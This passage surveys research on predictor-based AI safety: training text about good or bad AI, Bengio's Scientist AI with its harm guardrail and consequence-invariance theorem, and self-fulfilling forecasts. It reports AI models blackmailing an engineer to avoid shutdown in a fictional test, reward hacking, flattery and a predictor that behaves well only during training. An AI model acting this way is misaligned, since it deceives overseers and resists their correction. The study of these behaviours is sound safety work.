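The model's predictions could also influence the events they describe. Hubinger and colleagues consider borrowing the counterfactual oracle's random draw and asking for a prediction of what happens when people ignore the answer. However, the model might assign a higher probability to an AI having tampered with the draw than to the result having come about by chance, and other AI systems might still anticipate the hidden answer. They consider it more promising to describe a world that contains no powerful AI. The model might also assign a high probability to its data coming from a simulation run by a future AI. They doubt that any prompt could fix this, since the simulation could contain whatever the prompt described.

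### Whether a chatbot is still a predictor

All of this assumes that the model only predicts text, but developers train chatbots further to give answers that people rate highly. If this training turns a model into an agent that seeks approval, a prompt that describes a human author will not remove that aim. Hubinger and colleagues think the goal of prediction is comparatively simple to learn, so they expect fewer problems with inner optimisers in the first stage of training, but they are much less certain about the effects of further training.

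They do cite one mathematical reason for hope. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original predictions. If training reaches the best possible balance between the reward and this penalty, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward acting as evidence. Suppose the original model gives a frank answer 90 per cent of the time and a flattering one 10 per cent, and the flattering answer earns two more points. With β = 1, the trained model flatters 45 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, it does so 86 per cent of the time.

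In this ideal case, the trained model still makes conditional predictions, but nobody has written down the condition. Training for helpfulness might make the model predict what a helpful AI would write, or what an AI pretending to be helpful would write. Real training also departs from the formula, since trained models often give mostly one kind of answer and few of the others that would earn just as much reward.

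In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a chatbot remains a predictor in an important sense. They say a language model learns to simulate many characters, and further training mainly refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, they report that when they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its "secret goal", the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that further training had encouraged this goal, so the model probably took it from such writing. Because the phrase implied that there was a secret goal, the completion is poor evidence that Claude had one.

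Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. If it is largely right, it answers the objection but makes the danger more immediate, because every chatbot reply is then a prediction of what an AI would say. Descriptions of AI in the training data could therefore affect how the chatbot behaves.

### Training on stories about bad AI

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers removing "AI doom" text from training data, because a model might learn from such text that powerful AI tends to be misaligned, and then act that way itself.

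Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, with the systems behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

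The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. The scenarios came in two sets. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set but not those in the second, which came from textbooks.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios like the documents | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
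|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding bad examples had a modest effect. Adding good examples had a much larger one, and only this effect carried over to the textbook scenarios. After the same further training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose badly only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. But the model with bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with a simple self-fulfilling prophecy. According to an online summary of *Alignment Pretraining*, later fine-tuning on harmless data moved models back toward their earlier rates. These small models only chose between two written options, which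 is much easier than carrying out a task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a larger test that found weaker effects. Researchers trained a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents and then trained it to reason. The documents still had a small effect in the expected direction on Tice and colleagues' scenarios. On more realistic conversations, models trained on good examples and models trained on bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have helped simply by making alignment a more prominent topic.

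Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, got a stronger result at Anthropic. They studied a fictional test in which an AI could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. They concluded that earlier Claude models blackmailed the engineer mainly because their safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on expectations from their original training data, which the researchers think most likely came from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories about well-behaved AI that did not involve blackmail, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the character documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

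The two companies' results may differ because Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behaviour and described a whole character, while OpenAI used Tice and colleagues' scenarios. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that favourable text can help, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because nobody trained a comparable model without science fiction.

The AI Futures Project doubts that text about bad AI has much influence in practice. It cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents about reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The model became more likely to hack, but every kind of later training that addressed its behaviour sharply reduced this tendency. Text with a good lesson can also have limited effects. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), after training on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible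 with being well behaved, a model defended this view in debate. It still became more broadly misaligned after it learned to hack. Prompts used during training that presented hacking as acceptable largely prevented this misalignment.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how little later training it takes to override the effect of such documents. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who assign ships according to a charter instead of maximising profit. They then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. In another run, they replaced 164 of the practice examples with ones that favoured profit, and the model followed the charter 13 per cent of the time. In conversation, this model still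 endorsed the charter about as often as before.

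## Scientist AI, a predictor trained without regard to consequences

Scientist AI is a proposed predictor that would estimate whether statements are true instead of predicting how documents continue. Its main advocate, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is developing the idea. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about it, describes the change as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

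Bengio's team presented the idea without equations in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argued that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence, restrict the ways to affect the world and have no goals. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes the unwanted goals of today's chatbots to training them to please people. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical argument that a different kind of training would probably avoid such goals.

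### From a document to an answer

The system first converts its sources into records that are either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if he said it. When the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the system records only that the society wrote this in 2025. It records something as plain fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. It records almost everything else as a claim by a named source.

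Developers then train a predictor on these records to approximate the Bayesian posterior. The posterior is the result of taking a prior, a set of initial probabilities that favours simple theories of how the world works, and updating it on all the records. For a question *y* in context *x*, the predictor's answer *Q*(*y* | *x*) should be close to *P*(*y* | *x*, data).

Suppose a new drug has a 30 per cent chance of working. Its maker would announce that it works 95 per cent of the time if it does, and 60 per cent of the time if it doesn't. After the announcement, the chance that it works is

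(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.40.

If a drug has a 30 per cent chance of working, and a careful trial would report success for 90 per cent of drugs that work and 5 per cent of those that don't, a successful trial would raise that chance to 89 per cent. A language model asked to continue the maker's press release would write that the drug works, whereas Scientist AI should put the chance at 40 per cent.

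No record shows whether the drug works, so the predictor has to infer it. When a record contains someone's claim, the design requires the system to consider that the person may have made it because it is true. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes other relevant statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. The system can improve its answer by averaging over several sets of these statements, and people can read the statements as an explanation.

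Finally, a program called the scaffold decides what to release. It can give the predictor's answer, withhold it, or check it for possible harm first.

This design partly addresses the problem of hostile authors. It would record a document written by a hostile AI as claims made by that source, and the predictor would estimate whether they were true. Similarly, text that tells the system to ignore its instructions would be recorded as words that someone wrote. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection, but note that an attacker might corrupt the program that makes the records.

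### A guardrail that estimates harm

People specify a harmful event *H*, and the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability *p* of *H* if it releases an answer and if it withholds the answer. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of *H*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a chosen amount α.

Say α is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 increases the log-odds by about 1.1, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the chance to only 1.2 in 10,000 adds 0.18 and passes. But if fifty answers each multiplied the odds by 1.2, the chance of harm would rise to about 48 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, *A*_safe, for the combined effect of all the answers. They acknowledge that checking each answer does not guarantee the system will stay within this limit.

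The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. That is often true when a user asks about explosives, but not when a user asks whether a river will flood tonight. Designers would need a different rule for questions that are dangerous to leave unanswered.

The guardrail has to estimate harm even when several theories fit the evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but always following the most alarmed member would block too much. The proposed guardrail instead multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product.

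| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm it predicts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.007 |
| B | 25% | 20% | **0.050** |
| C | 5% | 60% | 0.030 |

The average prediction is 8.7 per cent, but this method uses theory B's 20 per cent. With enough data, the method will never underestimate the harm, provided the data are independent samples and the correct theory is on the list. Until then, theory C could be correct, which would make 20 per cent far too low.

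### What training may not reward

Bengio and colleagues call training consequence-invariant if no part of it rewards, penalises or selects a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of its deployed answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those consequences, and training may penalise it when its forecasts differ from the posterior. But training must not favour a predictor because its answers led to fewer bank runs or made the world easier to predict.

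The rule also covers how developers choose between versions of a model. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, selecting among learners was enough to produce hidden incentives, so a company would break the rule if it released several predictors and kept the one with the best public record. The company could still record what happened after the predictor's answers and include those records in later training data, but only as ordinary evidence.

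The mathematical definition uses rearrangements of possible futures that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. If σ is such a rearrangement and *J* is the training penalty, then *J*(*Q*) must equal *J*(σ*Q*) for every predictor *Q*, and each training step must treat *Q* and σ*Q* the same way. An objective that favored one future over an equally likely alternative would fail this test, because swapping the two would change the penalty.

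One of their examples is a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a chance between 25 and 75 per cent that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true chance. Every forecast in this range is correct, so an ordinary predictor could steer the marker without ever making an error. Swapping left and right does not change the prior, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 60 per cent at position 3 must announce 40 per cent at position −3. It cannot steer the marker to position 10 from everywhere, because it would have to announce more than 50 per cent at both 3 and −3. It could still steer the marker to zero by announcing 40 per cent at 3 and 60 per cent at −3, because the swap leaves zero in place. The definition excludes a target only if some allowed rearrangement moves it.

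Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process, but not of every predictor it produces, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. They acknowledge that the requirement is hard to check by observing a system's behaviour.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, after the guardrail has checked them, would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*_safe. Their main theorem is

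probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Randomly initialised predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their training penalty, and *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. *C*_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

Suppose at most one in a billion predictors in any band is dangerous before training, and training makes them at most a thousand times more common. The chance of getting a dangerous one is then at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which is useless because every probability is at most 1.

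The proof is short. The dangerous fraction in each band is at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the overall fraction cannot be higher, no matter how training distributes predictors among the bands. Showing that the product is small is harder.

For *R*_shell, Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users. To let this happen, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user. If these 10,000 errors were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only for scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

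However, that number is tiny almost entirely because the calculation assumes that errors on different messages are independent. A neural network applies what it has learned across many cases, so a single learned error, such as treating all praise as harmless, could make it misjudge most of the 10,000 messages. If one predictor in a thousand had that error, *R*_shell would be at least about one in a thousand, and a thousandfold increase during training would make the bound useless. The appendix acknowledges a more general version of this problem, in which the harmful errors lie along directions that many predictors in a band share.

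For *C*_bad, they argue that no training signal favours dangerous predictors, so training could make them more common only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something that training does favour, such as coherence. They suggest looking for such a correlation by testing whether gradients or other training measurements can distinguish dangerous predictors from safe ones with similar penalties. This would be a useful experiment, but researchers would have to build the dangerous predictors themselves, and those might differ from ones that arise by accident.

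Rubi and Johannes are less optimistic. They think an oracle that ignores its own influence would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training setup that would make one more likely. They consider what aims a trained model might have, whereas the theorem concerns how often those aims would cause a particular harm. Both views could be right if many predictors took their own influence into account but few were able to get a harmful plan past the guardrail.

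The argument depends mainly on four assumptions.

| Assumption | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band. | An informal argument from geometry, which nobody has yet established for a specific harm |
| Training does not make them much more common. | The absence of any reward for consequences |
| A perfect predictor with the guardrail would stay within *A*_safe. | None in general, so designers must check it for each use |
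| Nobody has arranged the prior or the data to steer the answers. | None, since the analysis does not cover such attacks |

With unlimited computing power, the predictor would match the posterior, and the first two assumptions would be unnecessary. The theorem is meant for the period before the predictor matches the posterior, when training might produce a dangerous predictor before it produces an honest one.

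### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only harm that comes from the predictor's own misalignment. It does not cover people who use honest answers to do harm, or mistakes due to too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by the posterior instead of the unknown truth. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, a predictor that calls it safe is working as designed, though people may die as a result.

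Bengio and colleagues also exclude agents built on the predictor, attacks through carefully worded questions, and predictors that influence each other, like the two counterfactual oracles that forecast semiconductor prices.

LawZero has not yet shown that the whole system works. The 2026 safety paper specifies what the program that converts documents into records must do, but it gives no finished algorithm for that program and reports no trained predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the paper a formal safety case and a new mathematical framework. In other industries, a safety case would also need evidence about a particular system.

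The design requires a predictor that does not start from an ordinary language model, so developers could not simply relabel an existing chatbot. Bengio and colleagues do suggest fine-tuning an ordinary model on the new kind of records as an early test of whether the method improves honesty and reasoning. LawZero has published experiments in which existing language models could detect when researchers added random noise to their internal activity or switched parts of it off. Developers sometimes switch parts off during training, so a model might be able to tell training from ordinary use. A predictor with a hidden aim could then behave well only during training.

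### Forecasts that change the outcome

The design lets forecasts influence events, but it treats a released answer as an intervention, as if someone had typed it in by hand. Ordinarily, an oracle's announcement of a 98 per cent chance of a bank run would be evidence that the bank was already in trouble. A predictor that treats the announcement as an intervention does not draw that inference, and considers only how the announcement could affect later events.

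The scaffold can therefore ask the predictor what would happen after each possible announcement. It looks for a number *q* that satisfies

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(announce *q*)),

where "do" marks the intervention. In the earlier bank example, both 5 and 98 per cent satisfy this condition. The scaffold then chooses between them by a rule that people have written down and can inspect, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted chance of harm. Here it would announce 5 per cent.

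This works better than the scoring rules that rewarded only accuracy, because those did not favor the harmless forecast. It also makes the choice of outcome explicit. But somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and in less obvious cases people may disagree about which self-consistent forecast is better.

If no self-consistent answer exists, the scaffold can choose the answer that comes closest. In the pandemic example, where the government acts only on forecasts above one half, a forecast of exactly 50 per cent leads to many infections, and one of 50.1 per cent leads to few. These forecasts have the smallest errors, but each is still wrong by about 50 percentage points. Choosing the most consistent answer therefore puts the forecast at the threshold, where a tiny change decides the policy, and the scaffold would have to rely on its harm rule to choose the higher number.

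### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom to choose among self-consistent answers, so his oracle reports a set of probabilities fixed by a rule.

In his example, a founder asks the oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. If the oracle announces 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the true probability becomes the number it announced. The 0.8 answer is unstable, because repeatedly correcting a slightly lower answer would lead down to 0.1, and repeatedly correcting a slightly higher one would lead up to 0.9. If the oracle declines to answer, the probability of success is 0.4.

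Requiring only that the reaction to a set fall within the set would not determine the answer, because {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this requirement and so does the whole range from 0 to 1. Heitzig therefore also considers what happens if readers narrow the answer down and act on part of it. Let *f*(*C*) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set *C*. He asks for the smallest set with

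*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}.

This set contains exactly the values that some reading of the answer would produce. He uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem to prove that a smallest such set always exists. If the answer has no effect on the outcome, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

The oracle can build the set step by step. Declining to answer leads to 0.4, so the set must include 0.4. Announcing 0.4 leads to about 0.31, and announcing both numbers leads to about 0.27. The process continues down toward 0.1 and never reaches 0.8 or 0.9, because it started below the precarious value.

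| Rule | Answer about the startup |
|---|---|
| Smallest set | Everything from 10 to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40% |
| Smallest set that includes 0.4 and every self-consistent forecast | 10 to 90% |
| Smallest interval, if uncertainty does not unsettle the founder | 10 to 40% |

The first answer is awkward to use because it has gaps. They arise because the founder in this example finds a wide range unsettling, which pulls the result back toward 0.4. The second treats all the self-consistent forecasts alike but gives little information about what will happen. The third runs from the result without an answer to the forecast that people would reach by asking again and again, but it depends heavily on the starting result. The interval would be 10 to 79 per cent if the result without an answer were 79 per cent, but 81 to 90 per cent if it were 81 per cent.

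People must also choose among these rules, although they can do so before anyone asks a question. The oracle has to estimate how readers would react to sets it has never announced, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this. His rule also ignores whether an outcome is good. The scaffold in the bank example selects the forecast that keeps the bank open, while his oracle reports whatever set the rule produces. This protects against a system with hidden preferences, but it misses a chance to prevent a disaster that nearly everyone would want to avoid.

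A set could still help the guardrail. When theories disagree about a harm, the system could compare the upper end of the estimate with the limit, then release the answer, withhold it or refer the decision to people.

### Whether a factual question gets a factual answer

One objection that Bengio and colleagues answer in their paper is that most human writing consists of claims, so a predictor might learn what people say without learning much about what is true. They reply that the predictor has to use the truth of each claim to explain why people made it. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact can explain a laboratory's measurement, a doctor's warning and a newspaper story, while a predictor that only modelled people's statements would have to explain each separately. They regard this as a premise that researchers still have to test.

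The example of the diamond in the vault raises a harder version of the objection, because training there could produce a reporter that answers as a thorough human observer would. Scientist AI might likewise learn to treat "the diamond is in the room" as meaning "a careful investigator would conclude that the diamond is in the room". Both meanings fit the records wherever investigators got the right answer, but they differ when the thief uses a method that no investigator knows.

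The reply is that a mistaken meaning would have to fit a huge network of measurements, translations, paraphrases and contradictions, and that the intended meaning explains them all more simply. This is plausible for diamonds and poisons, which affect the world in many ways that nobody reports. It is weaker for facts that people learn only through other people's judgements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their solution is partial, and argue that errors of this kind would cause a disaster only if they were coordinated. But one mistaken meaning would produce the same error in every question that used it, just as one mistaken belief could make the chatbot's guardrail fail thousands of times.

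In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claimed that people can trust the predictor when it expresses high confidence, though it may not reveal everything it has worked out. This is less than full honesty but would still be valuable. That trust also depends on the predictor's sentences meaning what people take them to mean.

Another objection is that the posterior might favor explanations of the data that involve a hidden, malicious agent. The reply is that an honest predictor would then expect that agent to cause harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious. People could also find the agent in the Explainer's statements. These safeguards work against a hostile agent that the predictor describes openly, but not against a hostile process in the network that never appears in its explanations. The argument relies on the theorem again to address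 such a process.

The objection about missing moral facts is easier to answer. The system can record that someone said "torture is wrong" without deciding whether moral claims can be true. It is therefore not guaranteed to discover what is right, and people have to define *H* themselves.

### How sharply prediction differs from agency

The commenter raymond d liked the direction of the 2025 paper but thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The paper had said that a chess program is goal-directed and a classifier is not. He said he could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality, and that it would become a chess player as soon as someone used its ratings to choose moves. He also argued that a superintelligent predictor might be able to choose among several theories that fit the data equally well but give different answers, and that people might never notice.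 The 2026 paper requires a single target, the posterior, which assigns a probability to each such theory. That removes the choice in principle, but a trained predictor only approximates the posterior and could still favour one theory within its margin of error.

One of the paper's co-authors replied that training methods fall along a spectrum. At one end is a system trained for years on a company's share price, taking many actions per second and seeing the results. Chatbots trained by reinforcement learning are further along, because their tasks are shorter and less connected to the world. At the far end, training depends only on a system's outputs and ignores their effects. The co-author thought the first kind of training would almost certainly produce a powerful agent and the last kind was much less likely to.

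raymond d agreed that the proposals would probably reduce agency, but expected most of the safeguards to fail against superhuman abilities. Another participant pointed out that a predictor may need more computing power than an agent to reach the same level of ability, for instance to find a cure for cancer. If more computing power also makes hidden goals more likely, some of the advantage disappears. The same person mentioned choosing a network's weights at random until one predicts well, and doubted that people would consider this safer than ordinary training. That bears directly on *R*_shell, which is small only if networks found in this way would almost never be dangerous.

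*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would lead to the same alignment failures as an agent, and that Bengio's method has practical and theoretical problems.

### Users who turn answers into actions

A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raised a simpler objection, that the system is an agent if people carry out the experiments it suggests or follow its advice in any way.

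The co-author answered that an oracle does not gain the property that makes agents dangerous when people act on its answers. An agent adjusts its outputs to what people will do, so that it still gets the result it wants. An oracle that aims only at truth gives the same answer whatever people plan to do with it, leaving aside self-fulfilling forecasts. For example, a user could ask for White's chance of winning after each of thirty possible chess moves and play the move with the highest chance. Another user who wanted White to lose could use the same thirty answers and play the move with the lowest. An agent that wanted White to win would have a reason to lie to the second user.

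This is a good reply to the claim that every useful oracle is an agent, but the thirty honest answers combined with the user's simple rule still produce a strong chess player. The commenter who had raised the issue of computing power then asked about someone who has an oracle suggest code for a robot and installs it without further thought. The chess example suggests that an oracle trained only for truth could push the world toward some outcome when used this way, because the user's question supplies the goal and the oracle's knowledge supplies the means.

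In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat this danger as a form of misuse, including loops like Tallinn's, in which someone repeatedly asks the system what to do next and then does it. They propose to control such misuse with guardrails, security around the system and laws. They leave safety arguments for agents built this way to future work.

The guardrail would help if the predictor could foresee that the robot code would cause *H*. It would be less reliable if an agent kept proposing actions until one passed, because that search would tend to find actions that cause harm in ways the definition of *H* does not cover. Bengio and colleagues accept that writing a definition that holds up against such a search might amount to solving the alignment problem. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because only the guardrail uses it and training never rewards the predictor for getting around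 it. That reasoning does not apply to an agent that gains something each time the guardrail lets an action through.

An honest predictor gives a careful user one protection that a manipulative oracle would not. The robot's owner can ask what else the code will do, including whether it will damage the house or injure a visitor, and should get a truthful estimate. But the owner has to think of the question, and a program that installs the code automatically will send only the questions its programmer wrote.
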